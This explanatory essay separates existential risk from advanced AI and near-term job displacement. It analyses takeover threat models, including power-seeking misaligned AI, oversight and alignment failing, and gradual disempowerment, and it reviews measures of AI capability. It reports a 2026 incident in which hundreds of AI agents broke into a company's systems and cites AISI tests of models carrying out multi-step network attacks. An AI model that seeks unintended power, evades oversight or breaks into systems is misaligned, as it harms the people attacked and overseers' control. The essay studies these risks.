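# Existential risk from AGI and near-term job loss: two separate concerns about AI

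## Two concerns, and the terms needed to tell them apart

In public debate, people often confuse two worries about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that future AI systems, far more capable than today's, could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. The other is that current systems and their immediate successors will do the work of customer service agents, nurses, teachers and others, so that employers need fewer of them. Both worries involve the same companies, but the worries are about different events and have different reasons behind them, and most of the evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

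A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 shows how easily the two concerns merge. The main witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened with a list of dangers and said that perhaps the "biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When questions began, he quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and asked whether Altman shared that concern (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

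Altman had not meant jobs. The line opens his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which never mentions employment. The post compares superhuman machine intelligence with an engineered virus, which Altman thought was more certain to come but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". At the hearing, he did not correct the senator and talked about work, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, would automate some jobs entirely and that better jobs would follow. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he still did not mention extinction.

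Blumenthal was guessing, and he has since treated the two concerns separately. In September 2025 he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that lists loss of control over an AI system and the erosion of healthy labour markets as separate kinds of incident. Senator Bernie Sanders also distinguished the two concerns in a statement of 2 December 2026, which NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'* reproduces. He named the possible loss of many millions of jobs, and then "a concern that is even greater", the future of the human race. People still use the terms loosely, though, and some of that looseness matters to the argument.

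### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. The Washington Times (2025) describes AGI as performing at least as well as humans and notes that researchers and developers disagree about such terms. Marcus used the term at the hearing without defining it. He said AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs and put it perhaps fifty years away.

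Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intelligence that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a lower bar for performance, requiring "artificial superintelligence" only to match humans across most domains, so a machine no cleverer than a good professional could pass. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches and have the potential to alter itself in ways that get round human oversight, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". Because the bill's definition includes the danger, using it to argue that superintelligence is dangerous assumes the conclusion.

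A third usage defines the term by reference to work. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026) reports on a panel where the physicist Max Tegmark spoke of companies trying to build superintelligence, which the article explains as systems that would outperform humans at every job. This definition helps explain why listeners hear a warning about extinction as a warning about employment.

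An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. That includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again decide how their world runs. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four outcomes:

- Extinction: human life ends completely.
- Near-extinction: the human population falls drastically over thousands of years.
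- Loss of autonomy: AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- Loss of control: AI systems hold political control over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as existential, but not mere loss of control. They add that this choice makes little difference to their argument, except that a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable. The exclusion is debatable. If AI systems governed humanity forever, however mildly, people would have lost their say over the future, which is an existential catastrophe under the broader definition above.

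"Loss of control" also has a much weaker sense. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, an AI system that deviates from its operators' rules, or acts beyond the scope they intended, counts as a loss-of-control scenario. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI firm Hugging Face. That incident seems to qualify under the bill, though it falls far short of AI systems governing a country. A forecast that loss of control is likely therefore means very little unless the forecaster specifies which sense they mean.

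Labour displacement is a fall in demand for human workers in a particular occupation because machines do its tasks. Demand for one kind of worker can collapse while total employment holds steady or grows. Altman described this pattern in his testimony, with some jobs disappearing and others being created. He also said that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", which suggests augmentation, where AI helps workers do a task instead of doing it in their place.

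### Six differences

| | Near-term labour displacement | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Workers in particular occupations, and those who live on their pay | Everyone alive, and everyone who would have lived later |
| How badly | Lost income, lower wages, the end of a trade | Death, or the end of human self-government |
| Can people reverse it? | Often, at a cost | No, or not for thousands of years |
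| Capability needed | Doing enough of a job's tasks, cheaply and well enough | Being able to overpower humanity |
| Mechanism | Employers buy software in place of labour | AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, or people use AI for mass destruction |
| Evidence | Payrolls, wages, vacancies, results of deployments | Arguments, forecasts, laboratory tests, warning incidents |

The mechanisms are close to opposites. AI displaces workers when it works as intended, since an employer who replaces a clerk with software wants software that follows instructions. The usual story of existential catastrophe starts from misalignment, which means that a system has goals, or acts on goals, that its developers and users did not intend. Altman's 2015 post argues informally that the machine need not be evil, because most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans", and self-preservation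 might go better without humans around. The general thesis, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. It is usually paired with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Cappelen and colleagues also count misuse as a route to catastrophe, for instance by a terrorist group with a very powerful system.

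The two concerns differ in how reversible the harm is, but the difference is easy to overstate. A clerk who loses her job at fifty-eight and never finds comparable work has suffered a permanent loss. Society can still respond, however. Blumenthal spoke of skill training and relocation, and a government can also pay people an income. All these remedies require a society that still exists and governs itself.

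The gap in capability between AI that could threaten humanity and AI that could replace workers may be narrower than talk of superintelligence suggests. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level AIs might threaten humanity through their numbers, without superior intelligence, if they controlled large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. That would still require human-level AI and people handing over the weapons, while part of a call centre can be automated without either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Even a strict limit of this kind could leave in place every system that now answers customers' questions.

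Many of the figures in circulation about job loss are projections, so the two concerns can't be separated by saying that one rests on hard counts and the other on guesses. At the 2023 hearing Hawley said that job loss "isn't speculative" and cited IBM, which he said was "potentially" laying off 7,800 people. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that AI could replace more than 11 per cent of US jobs, and a British estimate that up to 3 million jobs are at risk within ten years. Neither number counts jobs already lost. Researchers often start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which does not measure jobs lost. Still, job losses can in principle be counted, and in ten years someone could check the projections against payrolls.

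No such check is possible for human extinction, and there are no past cases from which to work out a rate. When the New York City Council questioned four AI companies in October 2026, its speaker, Julie Menin, concluded that none could quantify the risk of "something cataclysmic", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). She found the answers "troubling at best". The companies may have been evasive, but it is hard to see how they could have given an honest number.

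### The arrival claim and the harm claim

The existential concern consists of two claims. The arrival claim is that someone will build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The harm claim is that such AI, if anyone builds it, would destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen and colleagues start from two similar premises and sort the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. The AI might never arrive, because the science proves too hard or governments ban the research. Or it might arrive and do no such harm, because its goals are compatible with human survival or because people can detect and disable the dangerous systems.

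The harm claim is a conditional, so it can be true even if the AI never comes. Put as probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(harm, given arrival)

Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, while another puts these chances at 10 and 90 per cent. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 9 per cent, but they disagree sharply about how likely AGI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's much-quoted 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity has the same ambiguity, because the figure alone does not show how likely he thinks each step is.

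If accepting a claim means thinking it more likely than not, there are four positions.

Some people accept both claims. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the New York council that on the current path it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction. If he means a permanent loss, he must accept both claims, because the probability that AGI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then causes such harm can exceed one half only if both probabilities do. It is less clear whether Tegmark accepts both. He puts the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at "a lot higher than 20%", which he could believe while being nearly certain that AGI will arrive and having real doubts that it would cause such harm.

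Others accept that superintelligence will arrive but reject the claim that it will cause harm. The nearest public example is Altman, ten years after his blog post. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* reports on a June 2025 essay in which he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that whole classes of jobs would disappear, while "we'll all get better stuff". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the view on harm in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, answering that the default is "for everything to be not fine". Altman is an imperfect example, because OpenAI warned in a November 2026 statement that even a perfectly aligned system vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". A clearer example would be an engineer who expects superintelligence within a few years and trusts ordinary training and testing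 to keep it obedient.

A person can also reject the arrival claim and accept the harm claim. In a 2015 post, Altman describes "many people" who think superhuman machine intelligence would be very dangerous but will never come, or is very far off, and calls this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". That seems unfair to anyone with a good argument for "never", and "far off" is a different view, since it postpones arrival rather than rejecting it. Marcus, with his figure of fifty years, was postponing arrival, which still leaves the harm claim to be decided.

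Finally, a person can reject both concerns. An economist, for example, might regard language models as useful software with limited potential, and think that even a far more capable machine would still be a tool that its owners direct. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the 2023 hearing that AI is "just a tool" and that "these systems are within our control today". Her remarks fit this position but don't show that she holds it, since she was speaking of the systems that existed then.

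That economist can still expect AI to put call-centre staff out of work next year. Near-term displacement requires software that does enough of a job's tasks at a price employers are willing to pay. It can happen even if the arrival claim is false, because the software doesn't have to be able to overpower anyone. It can also happen if the harm claim is false, because that claim concerns only what systems able to overpower people would do. The witnesses of 2023 argued this way. Altman expected GPT-4 to eliminate some jobs while insisting that people had a great deal of control over it, and Montgomery expected some jobs to "transition away" because of tools she considered under control.

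Existential risk also doesn't depend on near-term job loss. Altman wrote in a 2015 post that progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". Someone who expects that could accept both claims and still predict few job losses beforehand, because the dangerous systems would arrive before most employers had reorganised.

The separation between the two concerns weakens as the forecast about jobs grows. Marcus's prediction that AGI will replace a large fraction of human work depends on something like the arrival claim, though still not on the harm claim. Some writers also hold that replacing workers could itself lead to catastrophe through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, politics and culture without a sudden takeover. Their argument assumes AI that can replace people almost everywhere, which is far more than a forecast about call centres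 assumes.

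## The argument for existential risk, premise by premise

Cappelen and colleagues analyse an argument with two premises. The first, the arrival claim, is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. The second, the harm claim, is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument covers the next few thousand years.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways a premise could fail, which they call survival stories. A technical or cultural plateau would defeat the arrival claim, while alignment or oversight would defeat the harm claim. Earlier writers mostly described a route to catastrophe and tried to defend it, and sceptics could answer that it was speculative. When the question is how humanity survives, sceptics have to defend their answers too, because the survival stories also rest on guesses about the future.

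### Four ways to survive

In a technical plateau, researchers never work out how to build AI that could threaten humanity, because the science is too hard. Some critics of language models argue that making them bigger will not produce AGI, or that developers will run out of human data to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years. A plateau that ended in 2150 would not save humanity in their sense, though it would matter a great deal to people alive now.

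A cultural plateau is a worldwide ban on research that would make AI dangerously powerful. Such a ban would be hard to achieve because people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, and the rewards for building it are large. Developers are also in a race, so a company or country that stops alone gives up the rewards and still lives with the risk its rivals create. Cappelen and colleagues regard an accident as one of the more plausible routes to a ban, since it could persuade doubters and give rival governments something specific to agree on. But the accident would have to be bad enough to frighten people, and worse accidents are less likely. Even large numbers of deaths do not always lead to a ban; cars, for example, kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

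Cappelen and colleagues use "alignment" in a weak sense, in which an AI system is aligned if humanity would survive it. A system that ignored its developers and spent its time on obscure mathematics would meet this standard, though it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense because nobody intended that behavior. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that developers will achieve even this weak form of alignment. Companies want AI workers that promote the company's success, and companies are in conflict with one another. AI systems and people would also compete for scarce resources and for control of the AI systems themselves. If a developer built a system that simply left for outer space, the developer would go back to work on one it could use.

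In the oversight story, AI systems exist that would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them. The difficulty is keeping this up for thousands of years. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as an operator noticing the danger or a shutdown switch working, and small risks add up. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand each year, independently of other years, humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through fifty years but only a 5 per cent chance of getting through three thousand. Better AI could also improve the safety measures, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety and danger to grow at uneven rates, with periods when people cannot yet control some new capability.

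### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divides the argument into more premises and sets a deadline of 2070. The report covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, so it excludes people using AI for mass destruction.

Joe Carlsmith's premises are about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they can predict with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

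| Premise (by 2070) | Claim | Credence in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | Arrival | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Arrival | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Harm | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion in all) | Harm | 65% |
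| 5. This power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Harm | About 37% for 5 and 6 together |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Harm | Included in the row above |

The first four credences multiply to 13.5 per cent. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent, so the credences for premises 5 and 6 multiply to about 37 per cent.

He doubts premise 2 mainly because planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem, since collections of specialised tools could do the same work. On premise 3, he expects that building a system that would never seek power in any circumstances will be very hard. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it will meet, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before anyone deploys it. Fear of lawsuits and regulation should also make companies wary of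 systems they are unsure about.

Premise 5 is in doubt because an AI system that seeks power may not get it. It might need money, computing power and secrecy, and people would be trying to stop it. Carlsmith thinks that a frightening enough failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even a global ban on some kinds of system. Premise 6 could fail if the AI systems that took over made a good future. Carlsmith is skeptical that intelligent systems will come to want what is right, observing that a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

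The premises do not divide quite cleanly into arrival and harm. People can have strong incentives to build something and still not build it, and Carlsmith does not mention systems in actual use until premise 4. The harm premises therefore include some doubt about arrival, which makes harm look a little less likely than it would if the systems were already running.

### What certainty about arrival would change

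Suppose someone proved that premises 1 and 2 are true. Carlsmith's 2021 credences put the chance of both at 52 per cent, so certainty would not quite double his estimate of the risk:

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

0.05 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.10

The chance of catastrophe by 2070 would rise from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent, so a person who accepted the proof and kept the other figures would still think catastrophe unlikely.

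In May 2022 Carlsmith announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Greater confidence that advanced AI would arrive is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because treating its arrival as certain raises the old estimate only to about 10 per cent. He had probably become more worried about harm as well, unless he was also counting routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

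The four survival stories work in a similar way. Cappelen and colleagues compare them to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity tosses the first, and if it lands heads, everyone is safe. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on, with destruction after four tails. The chance of destruction is therefore:

P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau) × P(no alignment, given neither plateau) × P(no oversight, given that the first three fail)

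With four fair coins, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If powerful AI is certain to arrive, the first two coins have already landed tails, and the chance rises to 25 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the total for several imaginary people. Splitting these figures at the point where powerful AI arrives shows how much of each total depends on harm.

| | Powerful AI arrives | Humanity destroyed, if it arrives | Humanity destroyed, overall |
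|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

Proof that the AI will arrive would change each person's estimate of the chance of destruction from the figure in the last column to the one beside it. The pessimist's estimate would change only modestly, because he already expected the AI. The strong optimist's would rise a hundredfold, but only to 1 per cent. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan roughly agree on how likely the AI is to arrive, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how likely it is to cause harm. The proof would widen the gap between their estimates from about 26 percentage points to 42.

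Evidence about when APS systems will arrive, however, can also affect the harm premises. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope on premise 3 is that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If he learned that APS systems would exist within two years, he would have to give up much of that hope. An early arrival would also leave more years before 2070 in which things could go wrong. But proof of an early arrival would matter because it would mean less time for safety research, and someone would still have to show that the research was likely to fail.

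Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", without endorsing any one of their imaginary people. To support this, they imagine someone who thinks there is at most an 80 per cent chance that a plateau saves humanity. That leaves at least a 20 per cent chance of powerful AI, so to keep the overall risk below 5 per cent, this person must be at least 75 per cent confident that humanity would survive it. They regard that as quite a strong commitment, but it may not be. Someone who gives alignment a 50 per cent chance, and oversight a 50 per cent chance if alignment fails, is already 75 per cent confident of survival. Anyone slightly more hopeful can keep the risk below 5 per cent, unless the case against alignment and oversight is strong enough to rule out even these modest hopes.

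### Do the layers fail together?

Engineers describe safeguards like these with the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends using several layers, arguing that no single safety technique is reliable enough. But extra layers help much less if whatever defeats one tends to defeat the others.

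The formula allows for this, because each probability is conditional on the failures before it, but people may forget the condition when they choose their numbers. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives the example of oversight. If AI becomes very powerful, people will probably use AI to oversee AI. But AI overseers are useful only if they are aligned, so those methods fail when alignment fails. Suppose a person gives oversight a 50 per cent chance of working and thinks that half of this comes from methods that need aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of working, and the total risk rises from 6.25 to 9.375 per cent. This is an increase of half, not of roughly a third as Grossi says.

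Grossi then adds that a ban is a crude form of oversight that has also failed by this stage. If the person divides the original 50 per cent equally among three kinds of oversight, and two of them are no longer available, the risk comes to about 10.4 per cent. The increase comes entirely from the harm claim. If arrival is certain, Grossi's two adjustments give 37.5 and 41.7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent from the four fair coins.

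Whether someone's estimate of 50 per cent for oversight needs these adjustments depends on what they had in mind. Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so a careful person would already have excluded the methods that are useless in that case. Grossi also treats alignment as all or nothing, but developers might align some AI systems and fail with others, and the aligned ones could help control the rest. He divides the probability equally among kinds of oversight using the principle of indifference (the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favour one), which he admits is controversial. His argument is more convincing about the direction of the error than about its size.

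Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to their four stories structurally independent, but accept that some overlap. If AI systems and people are in conflict over control, the systems will be harder to align and oversee. One safeguard can also undermine another. In a scenario they describe, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

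Grossi worries about the reverse case, in which people try to ban powerful AI and fail. In his scenario, research loses its funding, AI becomes powerful anyway by improving itself, and people understand it less well than if they had continued the research. The system might also conclude from the attempted ban that humanity was a threat. If he is right, the chance of harm depends partly on how powerful AI is developed, and a single estimate of that chance is an average over very different scenarios.

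### Missing stories and missing premises

The four stories may not be the only ways to survive. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung imagines a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned and beyond human control. None of them destroys humanity, because the others would stop any system that tried to take over. Overlooking possibilities like this leads people to overestimate the risk, so Dung treats the survival-story method as giving an upper bound. Carlsmith's method can underestimate the risk, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. Carlsmith describes the resulting estimates as lower bounds.

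Dung recommends using both methods and checking one against the other. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This would happen to someone who accepted Carlsmith's revised figure of over 10 per cent and also gave each survival story a 50 per cent chance. Carlsmith's figure should be lower than the estimate from the survival stories, because it covers only power-seeking AI and stops at 2070.

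Grossi shows that it is hard to add a fifth layer for survival stories nobody has thought of, because the size of the correction depends on how many there are, which nobody knows. One such story with a 50 per cent chance of success would halve the risk, from 6.25 to 3.125 per cent. Four such stories, each with the same chance, would cut it to 0.39 per cent.

In their published replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound, and they are willing to add the world of many AI systems as a fifth story. They doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to a host listing the likely reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that was not on the list. The analogy is weak at the crucial point, because hosts know from experience why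 people skip parties, but no one has seen a species survive machines more powerful than itself.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) also objects that the case against alignment leaves out a premise it needs. Cappelen and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals and will have reasons to seek power. Svarc replies that countries also have conflicting goals, and it does not follow that they will destroy humanity. Wanting some power is also different from wanting as much as possible. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it is not always in his interest to get more. The argument needs the stronger claim that for a wide range of goals an AI system might have, its best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc is right that a tendency to seek power does not by itself establish this claim.

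Cappelen and colleagues give two replies to the comparison with countries. First, countries hold back partly because their rivals could hurt them, and people might be unable to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. Second, over thousands of years, countries might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Cappelen and colleagues also say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail. The tendency to seek power is one consideration among several, and their argument only needs it to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

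That may be enough against the strong optimist, but it does little to establish a 5 per cent risk. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, the chance of harm given its arrival must be 25 per cent for the overall risk to reach 5 per cent. The strong optimist starts from 1 per cent, so the other considerations would have to supply most of the difference.

### Danger that builds up slowly

In the coin model, the danger ends as soon as one coin lands heads. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that this holds for every kind of risk. Following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, she distinguishes decisive risks, such as nuclear war, from accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis, in which banks become fragile over many years until a shock they could once have absorbed brings down the system. As economies, governments and armies come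 to depend on AI, it could gradually weaken them in the same way. Even if technical progress then stopped, people might not be safe, because the systems already in use could do the damage.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their time frame is long enough to include such cases. They would say that no technical plateau had occurred if fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over hundreds of years, because those systems were powerful enough to do so. This preserves the formula but changes the meaning of its first number. Anyone who had taken a plateau to mean that AI never gets much better than it is now would have to lower their estimate of the probability that a plateau will save humanity.

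Vredenburgh also wants the definition of existential risk to include a future in which people survive with miserably low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves this out but suspect including it would make little difference. They argue that if competition for resources led AI systems to reduce people to bare subsistence, the same competition would probably push them below subsistence, and humanity would die out.

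### How far to trust the numbers

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his figures "very lightly". The premises are too vague for a proper forecast, and he notes that he mostly discusses these questions with people who already worry about them. The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than a 90 per cent chance of being true can give a six-premise argument at most a 53 per cent chance of being sound, and a ten-premise argument at most 35 per cent. People may also fail to fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. He therefore restates the argument with fewer premises in an appendix, but warns that a shorter version can hide how many things have to go wrong. He gives numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it harder to see where people disagree.

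Grossi makes a more basic objection, which relies on the distinction economists draw between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or do not exist. He thinks the chance of destruction by AI is uncertain in this sense, and that no one can give even a range for it without first making an assumption about the unknown survival stories. The ranges people do give are wide enough to lend him some support. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24 to 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent, but the corrected range is still very wide.

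The doubt about precision applies to each of the totals above, but less to the division between arrival and harm, which does not depend on particular figures.

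## The claim that advanced AI will arrive

The claim that advanced AI will arrive does not specify when. A person can think that AI powerful enough to threaten humanity is possible but doubt that anyone will build it, or expect it eventually but not this century. Most of the evidence people cite for the claim is about the speed of progress, so it bears mainly on whether such AI will come soon.

### Whether it is possible, and whether anyone will build it

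One objection is that the idea of superintelligence does not make sense. Intelligence covers learning, reasoning, language, creativity and much else, and these abilities may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Cappelen and colleagues, citing the philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad, note that AI could then outdo people at one well-defined task after another without becoming more intelligent overall. They also give Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a being that thinks ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster.

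The objection applies more to the term "AGI" than to the danger. A machine far better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design could threaten them whether or not anyone called it AGI.

Whether people will build such a machine depends on money and politics as well as science. Language models have become predictably more accurate as developers used more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This investment shows that companies expect more computing power to keep improving their models, though they could be wrong.

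AI companies could also decide to stop, but there is little sign that they will. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Two months later, outside researchers found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

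### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has this form:

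P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

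In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

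METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so these values are approximate. Growth is still very fast, but the measured rate depends on the starting year. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasts differ greatly depending on which rate is used. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes five doublings. Counting from the end of 2025, that would happen around March 2027 at the fastest rate and around August 2028 at the slowest.

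By May 2026, most of METR's tasks were too easy to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate a 50 per cent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it had few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and used estimates for the rest.

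Marcus thought the excitement about the Mythos result was overdone. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* he argued that 50 per cent is a low bar, and that the graph would leave plenty of headroom if METR required 80 or 95 per cent. The curve above can be used for a rough estimate. Marcus puts the Mythos horizon at 16 hours, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours. These figures make b equal to 1, which gives a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95 per cent success and about 10 minutes at 99 per cent. Nobody has tested the ends of the curve, and METR says it would need many more short tasks to do so. But if the shape is even roughly right, the gap between a task that AI can sometimes do and one that an employer could leave to it unchecked is very large.

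METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its human testers came to each task without background knowledge, much like new hires, so an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier work.

METR tried to address some of this in November 2026 with new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models lagged on judgement. When METR asked them to design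 new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Cyberattack tests and the capabilities index

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured similar growth in AI's hacking ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

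AISI also runs models through simulated attacks on whole networks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Hacking is one of the skills that could make AI dangerous, so these results bear more directly on the claim that advanced AI will arrive than a general coding score. But AISI cautioned that they do not show how the models would fare against companies that defend themselves, or when AI will reach any particular threshold.

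The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. This lets researchers compare models from different years, even after the newer ones have mastered the older tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five ECI points goes with a doubling of METR's 80 per cent time horizon.

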